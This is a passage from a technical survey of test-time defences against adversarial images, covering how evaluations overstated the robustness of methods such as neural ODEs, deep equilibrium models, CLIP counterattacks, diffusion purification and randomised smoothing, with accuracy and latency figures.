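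The defence that raises confidence in the first guess could never have worked, because it keeps the fast network's label apart from rare rounding errors. If the network first labels an attacked cat as a dog, the defence makes it more certain of "dog". The higher confidence flattens the loss, which hinders attacks that rely on scores or gradients. But under an attack that uses only the final label, accuracy was 66.6% with and without the defence. Testing both versions on attacked images made against the fast network lowered both figures to 63.7%.

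The original test of the generative model used BPDA, although the purification consists only of forward passes, which an attacker can differentiate directly. Croce and colleagues differentiated through these passes, averaging over 200 random runs at each step. Ten steps halved the reported accuracy.

### Counting unaltered photographs as attacks survived

Several of the original scores were too high because of a default setting in AutoAttack. Designers ran AutoAttack on the fast network, then tested the slow defence on the images it returned. When AutoAttack fails to fool the fast network, it returns the original photograph unchanged.

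Kang and co-authors added their differential-equation defence to an adversarially trained network. AutoAttack fails to fool that fast network on about 539 of every 1,000 images, and it returns those images unaltered. The slow defence labels most of them correctly, and each correct label is counted as a resisted attack even though the image was never altered. The altered versions that AutoAttack tried and discarded might have fooled the slow defence.

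The images on which AutoAttack succeeds are also weak tests. AutoAttack isn't designed to raise the network's confidence in a wrong label, so an image may end up only just across the class boundary, and almost any change by the defence could move it back.

Croce and colleagues instead ran a version of PGD for 100 steps on every image and kept the altered image with the highest loss, whether or not it fooled the fast network. Robust accuracy with the differential equation was 52.2% on these images, down from 60.9% on the images AutoAttack returned. AutoAttack's default setting also added about 3 points to the robust accuracy of each of two other defences, one that lowers confidence in all classes and one that matches views.

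### Solving a differential equation

Some networks need an optimisation or a similar search just to compute their ordinary output. In a residual network such as ResNet-50, each block computes a change and adds it to the features, so $x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k)$. A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces this series of jumps with a continuous rate of change:

$$\frac{dx(t)}{dt} = f(x(t)).$$

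A numerical solver starts from the image's features and follows the equation to a set end time. With a fixed step size, every image takes equally long. An adaptive solver makes two estimates of each step. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it tries a shorter step, so latency can vary from image to image. A tighter tolerance gives a more accurate solution but takes longer because it requires more steps.

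Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed an equation that is provably stable, meaning that a small enough change in the input causes only a small change in the output, however long the equation runs. The theorem doesn't establish that 8/255 is small enough. Still, a 10-layer ResNet with this equation in place of its first layer, trained on clean images only, scored 62.4% against 20 steps of PGD at about that budget. A similar network with adversarial training scored 45.2%.

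They then found that the classifier was much less robust than this result suggested. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which also follows gradients but uses a different loss, reduced the 62.4% to zero. SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, reduced it to 11.7%. The adversarially trained network kept 39.8% under Carlini–Wagner and 66.0% under SPSA.

The apparent robustness came from the adaptive solver. With either of two fixed-step solvers, PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. An ordinary neural ODE, without the stability guarantee, showed the same pattern, scoring 0% with fixed steps, 42.7% with an adaptive solver at a loose tolerance, and 36.2% at a tolerance 100 times tighter. The solver took two steps at the loose tolerance and three or four at the tight one, so the slower, more accurate setting looked less robust. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the solver changing its steps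 as the image changes, which disturbs the gradients PGD relies on, especially at a loose tolerance.

### Searching for an equilibrium

A deep equilibrium model applies one layer over and over until its output stops changing. With *x* for the image and *z* for the network's internal state, it looks for a state $z^*$ that satisfies

$$z^* = f(z^*; x).$$

Suppose the layer halves the state and adds the input, and the input is 3. Starting from 0, the state goes to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and approaches an equilibrium of 6, where another pass changes nothing. If an attacker raises the input to 3.1, the equilibrium moves to 6.2, and extra steps bring the state closer to that new value.

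*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2023) found that running the solver for longer made a model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images much more accurate on clean images but gave it no resistance to PGD. Clean accuracy was 38.8% after one step, 89.6% after three and 92.5% after eight. Under PGD, accuracy was 2% after one step and 0% after every later step.

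With adversarial training, running the solver for too few steps caused gradient masking. One model's accuracy was 80.0% under PGD, slightly higher than its 78.2% on clean images, but Square Attack, which needs no gradient, cut it to 6.0%. The model's solver had stopped after eight steps, far from equilibrium, while the standard gradient formula assumes that the solver has reached equilibrium. Models trained in the same way needed about 18 steps to reach it.

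Stopping a 50-step solver early left a model with 12.4% accuracy when Yang and colleagues aimed the attack at its intermediate states. Early stopping had given 75.3% under an ordinary PGD attack, which made the intermediate states look more robust than the final one. The best defence they found for that model averaged the states over all the steps and kept 39.2% accuracy. A model that used eight steps and a different training gradient kept 47.1% with the same averaging.

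They describe their best equilibrium models as competitive with feedforward networks of similar size. Under the most damaging attack on each model, the equilibrium models scored slightly lower. The smaller one scored 47.1% and a ResNet-18 scored 48.5%. For models almost five times as large, the scores were 51.7% and 52.2%.

### What more optimisation buys

A follow-up combined an equilibrium model with image purification, and measured both speed and robustness at many settings. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, noticed that attacked images tend to leave the model undecided between classes. Entropy measures this indecision. If $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to class *j*,

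$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j .$$

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it gives every class equal probability. At set points during the solver's eight steps, the defence pauses the solver, takes gradient steps on the image to lower the entropy, and continues with the altered image. The table shows the effect on one adversarially trained model. The first column is the number of pauses multiplied by the number of gradient steps at each.

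| Gradient steps on the image | Images per second | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9 | 51.1% |
| 1 | 49.6 | 52.9% |
| 8 | 32.1 | 54.7% |
| 40 | 11.7 | 55.2% |
| 160 | 6.5 | 55.0% |

Making the model three times slower added 3.6 points, but making it eight times slower added only another half a point, and the slowest setting did no better. Under AutoAttack, 40 steps raised the score from 49.6% to 51.5%. A ResNet-18 trained with the same method scored 49.1%.

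Even this modest gain may be an overestimate. Yang and colleagues followed Croce and colleagues' testing guidelines and tried 144 versions of their attack. Those built against the full defence lowered accuracy to 55.18%, and those built against the same model without the image corrections lowered it to 55.19%. Either the corrections offer an attacker nothing to exploit, or the attacks were not properly adapted to them.

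### Advice for testing, and the case for continuing

Croce and colleagues recommend several checks for any defence that optimises at test time:

- Transfer attacks from the fast network underneath and from other public models, and keep the altered images even when they failed to fool those models.
- Try attacks that use only scores or only labels, and check that the slow defence beats the fast network against them.
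- Attack the full defence with strong gradient methods, several losses and many restarts.
- If the gradient is missing or vanishes over many steps, use BPDA and try several substitutes for the backward pass.
- If the defence is random, average over many runs or fix the random numbers at each attack step.
- Design an attack for the particular defence. If it does less damage than a generic attack, the test is probably faulty.

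They also ask researchers to report how much robustness a defence gains relative to the computation it uses. They call their own results disappointing but still consider the approach promising, since nine failures don't rule out another design that works. They add that slowness could become a strength if a defence made the attacker do even more computation. None of the nine demonstrably withstood a determined attacker this way.

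### Test-time defences for CLIP

*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) added up to five rounds of correction to SOAP, which raised the time per CIFAR-10 image from 0.69 to 3.03 seconds. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) describes a different defence that made classification more than 1,000 times slower, even on small pictures of handwritten digits. It recommends a training-time defence when latency matters.

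Much of the newer research is on protecting CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, does the same for phrases such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the phrase whose embedding is most similar. It can therefore sort images into classes it wasn't trained on. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute for such a large model and can damage this ability, which makes a defence at test time more attractive.

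*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduced test-time counterattacks, or TTC. The defence assumes that an attacker has moved the image's embedding into a bad region, and uses PGD to push it out. With *f* for the embedding, it solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 4/255}\; \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert_2 .$$

The objective moves the embedding away from where it started but not towards the correct class. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) found that TTC's accuracy on one set of photographs fell from 78.8% under a weak one-step attack to 26.3% under a 100-step attack with four times the budget. Their version counterattacks several altered views of the image, pushes harder on views that seem more corrupted, and averages the results. It scored 80.6% under the stronger attack.

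Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, avoid optimisation altogether. They compare the image's embedding with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the differences all point in roughly the same direction, they take this as a sign of an attack and shift the embedding along that direction. They timed several defences on 1,000 images:

| Defence | Time for 1,000 images | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 3.6 s | 1× |
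| ATAC | 18.4 s | 5× |
| TTC, five steps | 20.7 s | 6× |
| R-TPT, which tunes the text prompts for each image | 916 s | 252× |

ATAC averaged 80.9% accuracy against PGD at 4/255 over 13 sets of images, but only 60.2% on clean images. A defence should not do better on attacked images than on clean ones. Su and Balogh found that the attack was revealing the true class. PGD pushes the embedding directly away from that class, so a defence that estimates the direction of the push can reverse it. When they let the attacker change every colour value by half the scale, ATAC's accuracy rose to 88.7% on six of the sets. A change that large can turn every picture into the same grey square, and no classifier could then be that accurate, so the attack was clearly failing to find images that would have fooled ATAC.

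Su and Balogh then designed attacks against the defences themselves. On another selection of six sets, ATAC fell from 76.7% to 7.2% and TTC from 16.5% to 1.3%. They call the 7.2% nontrivial, but the result closely resembles those for the nine earlier defences.

Researchers still test many CLIP defences only against attackers who don't know about the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this as the standard test, and uses only adversarial images made against plain CLIP. The argument for this test is that CLIP's weights are public while the defence may be secret. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports 99.4% accuracy for a defence that, like ATAC, estimates the direction of the attack. When attackers took the defence into account, it still flagged about 81% of the adversarial images, but the direction it estimated pointed away from the true class.

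Adapting the weights can also make a model fragile. Tent, a method designed for natural changes in images, updates a network at test time to lower the entropy of its predictions. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that Tent scored 5.0% on transferred PGD images. A wrapper that combines predictions from altered copies raised this to about 73%, but the paper leaves defending against an attacker who knows about the wrapper as an open problem.

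### Doing the extra work in advance

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, move the extra work to before any test image arrives. The last layer of a classifier multiplies a list of features by a set of weights $\beta_c$ to get the score for class *c*. Their method changes only these weights:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the features.
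2. Find the main directions $u_i$ in which the features vary, and the amount of variation $\lambda_i$ along each.
3. Score each direction for each class with $s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i(\beta_c^\top u_i)^2$.
4. Keep the highest-scoring directions for each class, and remove from the weights everything that lies outside them.

A direction scores highly if the features vary a lot along it and the class relies on it. If a limited change to the image can shift the features only by a limited amount, it is less likely to mask a direction with large natural variation. The new weights are $\tilde U \tilde U^\top \beta$, where $\tilde U$ holds the directions that remain. The program computes these weights once and replaces the old ones with them, so the network keeps the same number of parameters and the same latency.

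Singh and colleagues report consistent gains over the original networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and two other datasets, under both transfer and adaptive attacks. Their method, which they present as a test-time defence, does not adapt to individual images. Once the weights are set, the classifier is an ordinary feedforward network, so researchers can test it with AutoAttack without approximating gradients.

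## Cleaning or classifying images with diffusion models

Diffusion models are best known for generating images. To train one, a program adds random noise to photographs at many strengths, and a network learns to predict the noise in each. The trained network can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time, over tens or hundreds of steps, until a new picture appears. The same network can clean a picture before a classifier labels it, or it can be used directly to find which label fits the picture best. Both methods take far longer than one pass through a classifier.

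### Drowning out the perturbation

DiffPure, the best-known cleaning method, comes from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the picture, up to a chosen level *t*\*.
2. Run the diffusion model from that level back to zero, removing the noise bit by bit.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step is a single line of arithmetic. With $x_a$ for the attacked picture and *n* for the random noise,

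$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;n .$$

The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as *t*\* rises from 0 to 1. At *t*\* = 0.1, α is about 0.9, so the picture keeps 95% of its contrast. The noise shifts a typical colour value by about 43 on the scale of 0 to 255, while an attacker with the standard budget can shift any value by at most 8. The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation, so that the diffusion model, which has learned only from clean photographs, can then restore a clean picture.

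The second step takes nearly all the time. DiffPure works backwards in steps of 0.001, so *t*\* = 0.1 means 100 passes through a large network, each needing the result of the previous one. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) timed DiffPure on ImageNet pictures at three noise levels but doesn't name the hardware. The noise column in this table is calculated from the usual noise schedule.

| Noise level *t*\* | Denoising steps | Typical shift of a colour value | Time per picture |
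|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 22 | 5.5 s |
| 0.10 | 100 | 43 | 11.1 s |
| 0.15 | 150 | 66 | 17.1 s |

Each step takes about 0.11 seconds, so three times the noise level takes three times as long.

The same setting decides how much of the photograph survives. Nie and colleagues proved that as *t*\* rises, attacked pictures and clean pictures become harder to tell apart as groups. But the noise also removes whatever distinguishes a cat from a dog. A second theorem limits how far the cleaned picture $\hat x$ can end up from the original *x*. With high probability,

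$$\lVert \hat x - x\rVert_2 \;\le\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2 + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1} + C_2\,\gamma(t^*),$$

where δ is the attacker's perturbation, γ grows with *t*\*, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on *t*\*. The last two terms are the damage that the cleaning itself may do. The bound is loose. For a CIFAR-10 picture at *t*\* = 0.1, the middle term alone is more than seven times the largest perturbation allowed at 8/255, so the theorem can't guarantee that cleaning brings a picture closer to the original. Nor does either theorem guarantee that the cleaned picture still belongs to the right class.

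In practice, an intermediate *t*\* works best. When Nie and colleagues raised *t*\* from 0.075 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.0% to 89.0%, while robust accuracy under a BPDA attack rose from 77.4% to 81.4%. At higher values, both fell. A designer with a longer latency budget therefore can't make use of the extra time simply by raising *t*\*. The other way to use it is to remove the same noise in smaller steps, but robust accuracy barely changed when Nie and colleagues took ten times as many steps.

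### Earlier ways to reconstruct a picture

Checking a picture against a model of what pictures look like is an older idea than DiffPure. Schott and co-authors applied classification by reconstruction to handwritten digits in 2018. The program measures how well a model of each class can reproduce the picture, then picks the class whose model does best.

A simple version of this method shows why it might resist attacks. Suppose the program finds that the closest picture its cat model can produce is at a distance of 5 from the input image, and the closest its dog model can produce is at a distance of 9. A perturbation of length 1.5 can change each distance by at most 1.5, so in the worst case they become 6.5 and 7.5, and the label is still "cat". An ordinary network's scores have no such limit and can change steeply under a small perturbation.

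The guarantee holds only if the search finds the exact closest picture and there is a clear gap between the classes. Digits on a plain background suit it well. Photographs are harder because a model may reproduce every class badly, and the gap between two poor reconstructions can be smaller than the perturbation.

Other researchers kept the reconstruction but left the labelling to an ordinary classifier. Defense-GAN, also from 2018, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces a picture from a short code in one pass. To clean a picture with a GAN, the program has to find the code that reproduces it, either by searching with optimisation or by training a second network, an encoder, to guess the code in one pass.

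Nie and colleagues compared these options on photographs of faces, using a classifier that decides whether the person wears glasses. Under a BPDA attack with a budget of 16/255, the 500-step search kept 10.8% accuracy, the encoder 75.0% and DiffPure 90.6%. Searching for 500 steps from the encoder's guess gave 26.4%. The extra time made the defence much worse than using the encoder alone, perhaps because a long search reproduces the attacked picture more closely, including the perturbation.

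On CIFAR-10, under similar attacks, an early purifier from 2018 scored 9%. Another, which used an energy-based model that learns to rate how natural a picture is, scored 54.9%, and a later, related method, ADP, scored 70.0%. DiffPure's 81.4% looked like the next step in a steady improvement, though all of these figures depend on the strength of the attack.

### Which label explains the picture?

A diffusion classifier goes back to the older idea and does without the ordinary classifier. It needs a diffusion model that takes a label as an extra input, so that it can remove noise on the assumption that the picture shows, say, a cat. The program adds noise to the picture, asks the model to predict that noise under each label in turn, and picks the label with the smallest average error:

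$$\hat y = \arg\min_y\; \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\Big[\big\lVert n - \hat n_\theta(x_t, t, y)\big\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture with noise *n* added at level *t*, and $\hat n_\theta$ is the model's prediction of that noise. If the picture shows a cat, the label "cat" should help the model separate the noise from the fur. The label helps only slightly, so the program has to average over many noise samples at many levels.

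The number of network passes is the number of draws multiplied by the number of labels. With 100 draws, CIFAR-10's ten classes need 1,000 passes and ImageNet's 1,000 classes need 100,000. At 0.11 seconds a pass, as in the DiffPure timings, classifying one ImageNet picture takes about three hours. A designer can reduce this time by dropping unlikely labels after a few draws, or by building a network that makes predictions for all labels in one pass.

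A diffusion classifier's passes don't depend on one another, whereas DiffPure's do, so with enough processors the classifier could finish in little more than the time of a single pass. This also helps an attacker, who can average gradients from many short computations instead of backpropagating through a hundred steps. The attacker still has to run all those passes at every step of the attack, and an attack that saves computation by using too few draws can make the classifier look more robust than it is.

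### Seconds per picture

Published timings of DiffPure differ by more than a factor of ten. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.1 seconds per ImageNet picture for a 100-step version on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is less than half the time Guesmi and Shafique measured for the same number of steps. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) gives about 53 seconds without naming the hardware, and Yeh and colleagues measured 35 seconds in their timing test.

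Speed-ups are therefore meaningful only within one paper. DBLP, a purifier that takes about 0.2 seconds, is about 265 times as fast as DiffPure according to the DBLP paper's timings, but it would be about 20 times as fast if compared with the H100 figure for DiffPure.

DiffPure takes 4.1 seconds per picture, which meets the 12-second limit for shop products but none of the tighter limits. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that it can't be used in real time. Keeping up with 460 products a second would take about 1,900 such processors if each cleaned one picture at a time.

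### Computing the right gradient

DiffPure's slowness also made it hard to attack properly. An attacker has to work backwards through every denoising step to find how each colour value affects the label. The usual method stores the intermediate results of each step, so a hundred steps take about a hundred times the memory of one. *DiffAttack* (2023), which presents an attack designed for these defences, describes two more obstacles that had defeated earlier automatic attacks: the gradient can vanish or explode over so many steps, and the noise is different on every run.

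Nie and colleagues avoided the memory limit with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and computes the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. This needs no more memory for a hundred steps than for one. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice both solutions contain small errors, so the attack follows a slightly wrong gradient.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a simpler shortcut whenever the full computation didn't fit in memory. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few long steps instead of many short ones. Their attack simulates the cleaning with this shorter version, which they called the surrogate process, so it can store every intermediate result and compute the gradient in the ordinary way. They then tested the resulting pictures on the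 full defence.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255. The last two defences don't use diffusion.

| Defence | Earlier kind of attack | Accuracy | Accuracy with better gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP, which steers the cleaning towards the submitted picture | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO, which rebuilds the picture from local patches | BPDA | 47.2% | 0.0% |
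| SODEF, which passes features through a differential equation | Adjoint method | 57.8% | 49.3% |

For DiffPure, both figures come from PGD with averaging over random runs (EoT). Changing only how the attack computed its gradient lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by 27.5 points. Under BPDA, previously the usual test for purifiers, DiffPure scored 81.5%, which overstated its robustness by almost 35 points.

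ADP and SODEF were also among the nine defences that Croce and colleagues attacked. Lee and Kim got almost the same result for ADP, but their result for SODEF was about 3 points lower.

AutoAttack was a poor test too. With the improved gradients, it left DiffPure's accuracy at about 63%, about 17 points higher than PGD with averaging did. Lee and Kim therefore recommend testing diffusion purifiers with the PGD attack, using gradients through the whole defence where memory allows and the surrogate process otherwise.

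All of these scores count one attempt per picture, which favours defences that use randomness. If the cleaning fails on a particular attacked picture one time in ten, an attacker who can submit that picture ten times has about a 65% chance of getting a wrong label at least once. Resubmitting the picture doesn't help against a classifier without randomness, because the answer is the same every time.

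Purification still has one advantage over adversarial training, which mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. DiffPure's diffusion model is trained without any attacks. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah report CIFAR-10 accuracy under attacks measured by three norms: ℓ∞, ℓ2, and ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Four fast, adversarially trained networks averaged between 34% and 36% over the three norms, and scored only 8% to 12% under ℓ1. DiffPure averaged 49%. Its ℓ∞ score was 42.2%, even lower than in Lee and Kim's test, so the comparison doesn't seem to rest on a weak attack. But most tests score these defences under ℓ∞ alone, and by that measure all four fast networks did better than DiffPure, with 64% to 71%.

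### More noise in fewer steps

Lee and Kim also proposed a purifier that cleans each picture eight times in a row, with gradually rising noise levels. NADD, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses more noise but fewer steps.

On CIFAR-10, NADD adds noise several times stronger than the entire colour range. Denoising from there would normally produce a picture of something else. To prevent this, NADD pulls the picture back towards the one the user submitted. At each step it takes the denoiser's result $d_i$ and mixes it with a target, which is the submitted picture $x_0$ plus a small random shift *u*:

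$$\hat x_i = (1-w_i)\,d_i + w_i\,(x_0+u).$$

The shift has a minimum and a maximum length, so that the result is close to the submitted picture but not identical to it. Apart from the shift, the target is the same as the submitted picture, so if that picture is adversarial, the target contains the perturbation too. NADD therefore has to stop the corrections before the end and let the denoiser finish alone. When Nguyen and colleagues left the corrections on throughout, robust accuracy was close to zero because the process rebuilt the perturbation.

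With the published CIFAR-10 settings, the weight $w_i$ stays above 0.85 throughout the corrections. The picture at each of those steps is therefore mostly the submitted picture again, which makes it hard to say how much the early denoising contributes. Adding more noise did raise robust accuracy up to a point, so the early steps have some effect, though perhaps only by making the result more random.

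The next table gives Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of the three purifiers. The times are for ImageNet pictures on one H100.

| Purifier | Denoising steps | Time per picture | CIFAR-10, PGD with averaging | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.1 s | 46.8% | 63.1% | 38.7% |
| Lee and Kim's, eight runs | 620 | 47.0 s | 55.8% | 70.5% | 42.2% |
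| NADD | 29 | 1.1 s | 59.5% | 71.1% | 44.2% |

The eight-run version took 11 times as long as DiffPure and scored 9 points higher under the stronger attack. NADD scored almost 4 points higher still, in about a quarter of DiffPure's time. Nguyen and colleagues report that NADD is 47 times faster than the eight-run purifier, but their own timings give a figure closer to 44. Each NADD step takes about as long as a DiffPure step, so NADD saves time by taking fewer steps. In an appendix, they also time NADD at longer settings, which take from 0.5 to 10.2 seconds for CIFAR-10 pictures and from 1.2 to 24.7 seconds for ImageNet.

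Even with these gains, the purifiers are roughly level with fast networks on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks the same size as the classifier in these tests scored 65% to 66% under PGD and 61% to 63% under AutoAttack. Under the attack that hurt it most, NADD scored 59.5%, slightly below the one-pass networks' worst results.

### Distilling a hundred steps into a few

Distillation trains a second network to reach the end of the denoising path in one or a few jumps. Such a network is called a consistency model, because it has to give the same answer from every point on a path. If $x_t$ and $x_{t'}$ are the same picture at two stages of denoising, the network *f* should satisfy

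$$f(x_t, t) = f(x_{t'}, t').$$

DBLP adapts this to purification. During training, the program attacks each picture, adds noise to the result, and teaches the network to turn that noisy version directly into the original, unattacked picture. In use, DBLP compresses the submitted picture into a smaller representation, adds noise, removes the noise in very few steps, and expands the result back into a picture. A map of the picture's edges guides the denoising to preserve fine detail.

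On ImageNet, Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah report 75.6% robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, and 74.8% under AutoAttack. Both figures are close to the 80.6% that the undefended ResNet-50 scores on clean pictures, and well above DiffPure's original AutoAttack result of 40.9% on a ResNet-50.

These results are also hard to believe. DBLP scores 78.2% on clean pictures, so the PGD attack lowered its accuracy by less than 3 points. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 and using 200 steps lowered it by only another point or so. Athalye and colleagues list such a small effect from a larger budget as a sign of gradient masking.

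DiffPure also loses little accuracy when the attacker ignores the cleaning. In Guesmi and Shafique's tests on ImageNet, it kept 65.4% accuracy on images made to fool the classifier alone, 2 points less than on clean images. Accuracy fell to 36.4% when the attack took DiffPure into account. DBLP's small loss looks much more like the first result than the second.

Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah list PGD, AutoAttack and Diff-PGD as their attacks, the last of which uses a diffusion model to make the adversarial image. They don't mention averaging the gradient over DBLP's random noise, although their table compares DBLP with Lee and Kim's purifier, which scored 42.2% under an attack that does this averaging. DBLP did worse against Diff-PGD at 8/255, scoring 63.0% with a ResNet-50 and 38.2% with a vision transformer, a different type of network. All the attacks used to train DBLP were on a ResNet-50,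 so part of its success with that network may come from having learned to undo attacks on it specifically.

Some attacks are so fragile that almost any change to the picture undoes them. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) blur each picture slightly and then sharpen it with a diffusion model trained to restore detail. They report that this is on average 44 times faster than other diffusion defences. In one of their tests, rounding AutoAttack's ImageNet pictures to ordinary whole-number colour values raised accuracy to 38%, and the blur raised it to 56%, before the diffusion model was applied. If a purifier is tested only on pictures like these, most of its score reflects how easily the attack is undone. An attacker who knew about the rounding would use whole-number changes from the start.

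Researchers have not tested all the fast purifiers equally hard. No one has shown that DBLP can withstand the kind of attack that brought DiffPure down to 46.8%. NADD has withstood such an attack, at least on CIFAR-10, where Nguyen and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged 20 random runs at each step. That test may even have been harder than DiffPure's, because with fewer than 38 purification steps the whole computation fits in memory and the attacker can use exact gradients instead of a surrogate. On ImageNet, however, NADD's 44.2% comes from AutoAttack, which overstated its CIFAR-10 robustness by more than 11 points.

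### What the steps are for

If a few denoising steps work as well as a hundred, the defence's robustness doesn't come from using a hundred steps. The noise that hides the perturbation is added in one operation, however long the denoising takes. Denoising is needed because an ordinary classifier can't reliably classify noisy images, and it takes many steps because diffusion models were designed to generate images that look good. A classifier may need much less denoising than that.

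Lee and Kim's attack supports this reading. The adversarial images they made against a shortened version of the cleaning process fooled the full version more than half the time. Similarly, when Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah gave DBLP more steps, robust accuracy rose only slightly while the time it took grew a lot, though this result covers only the attacks they used.

Randomness may matter more than the number of steps. Nie and colleagues ran the same diffusion model from the same noise level, with and without a little fresh noise at every denoising step. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.6% with the fresh noise, which DiffPure uses, and 39.9% without it. Drawing the random numbers takes almost no time. But random noise also interferes with attacks, and the later drop to 46.8% suggests that most of the 31-point difference was not real robustness.

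Distillation, like adversarial training, shifts computation from run time to training. DBLP's network needed 20,000 rounds of training, with an attack on every batch of images, before it could clean an image in 0.2 seconds. Its robust accuracy was 75.6% with the distillation training and 65.1% without it.

Even the fast purifiers are slow for most applications. DBLP takes 0.2 seconds, which is more than twice the loosest driving limit and about 13 times the limit for online classification. A purifier with a single denoising pass might meet these limits if its network were small enough. Some certified defences also use a single pass, but they repeat it on many noisy copies of the image.

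## Voting over many altered copies of the image

Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of a picture and returns the class that wins the most votes. For each picture, the program can also compute a distance and prove that no change within it alters the winning class. The proof takes thousands of passes through the network, but the copies are independent, so parallel hardware can process many at once.

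### From votes to a guaranteed radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version of the guarantee that most later work uses. Their program certifies a picture in four steps:

1. Make 100 copies, shift every colour value in each by its own random amount, and note which class the network picks most often.
2. Classify a fresh set of noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
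3. Compute *p*, a cautious lower estimate of the share of votes the class would get from endlessly many copies. The estimate is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If *p* is above one half, return the class and a radius. Otherwise abstain.

The random shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on the colour scale from 0 to 1. The radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. No change with an ℓ2 length below *R* can alter the majority.

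The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original picture and one around the altered picture. If the alteration δ is small, the clouds overlap heavily, and the network gives the same answers wherever they overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, in which every copy that votes for another class lies on the side towards which δ moves the cloud. The winning share then falls from *p* to

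$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 93.3%, a change of length 0.5 can reduce the share to 69% at worst, and a change of length 0.75 can reduce it to 50%, so the radius is 0.75.

This proof covers every change of a given length and every possible network, so it doesn't matter which attack found the change. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certified accuracy, the share of test images that the program labels correctly with a radius of at least *r*, is a lower bound, apart from the 0.1% chance of error on each image.

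Like Counter-Attack's check, the guarantee also works on a picture that someone has already altered, provided the original lies within the radius around it.

### What a thousand times more copies buys

Even if every copy votes the same way, a small sample can't prove that the true share is close to 100%. When all *n* copies agree, the lower estimate of that share at 99.9% confidence is $p = 0.001^{1/n}$. The table uses σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies on one graphics card, and the other times in the table are scaled from that.

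| Unanimous copies | Lower estimate *p* | Certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 0.00 | 0.01 s |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 | 0.11 s |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 | 1.1 s |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 | 11 s |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 | 110 s |

Going from 100 copies to 100,000 takes a thousand times the work and, even if every copy gets the same label, makes the certified radius only about 2.5 times as large. If the true share of copies that get the winning label is 99%, the certified radius cannot exceed 1.16, however many copies are used.

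Extra copies let a designer prove more of the classifier's existing robustness, but don't increase it. To increase the radius further, the designer has to raise σ, which lowers accuracy because heavier noise hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of clean pictures correctly with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

### Proving a radius and giving an answer

A classifier in use needs only enough copies to tell which class is ahead, since it can return a label without certifying it. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' program took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture and scored 65%. A designer can certify a set of test pictures once, to learn how robust the classifier is, and then answer live requests by voting over fewer copies.

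The program abstains when the vote is too close to call, which happens more often with fewer copies. It abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain often by altering pictures until two classes are nearly tied, even when the change is shorter than the certified radius.

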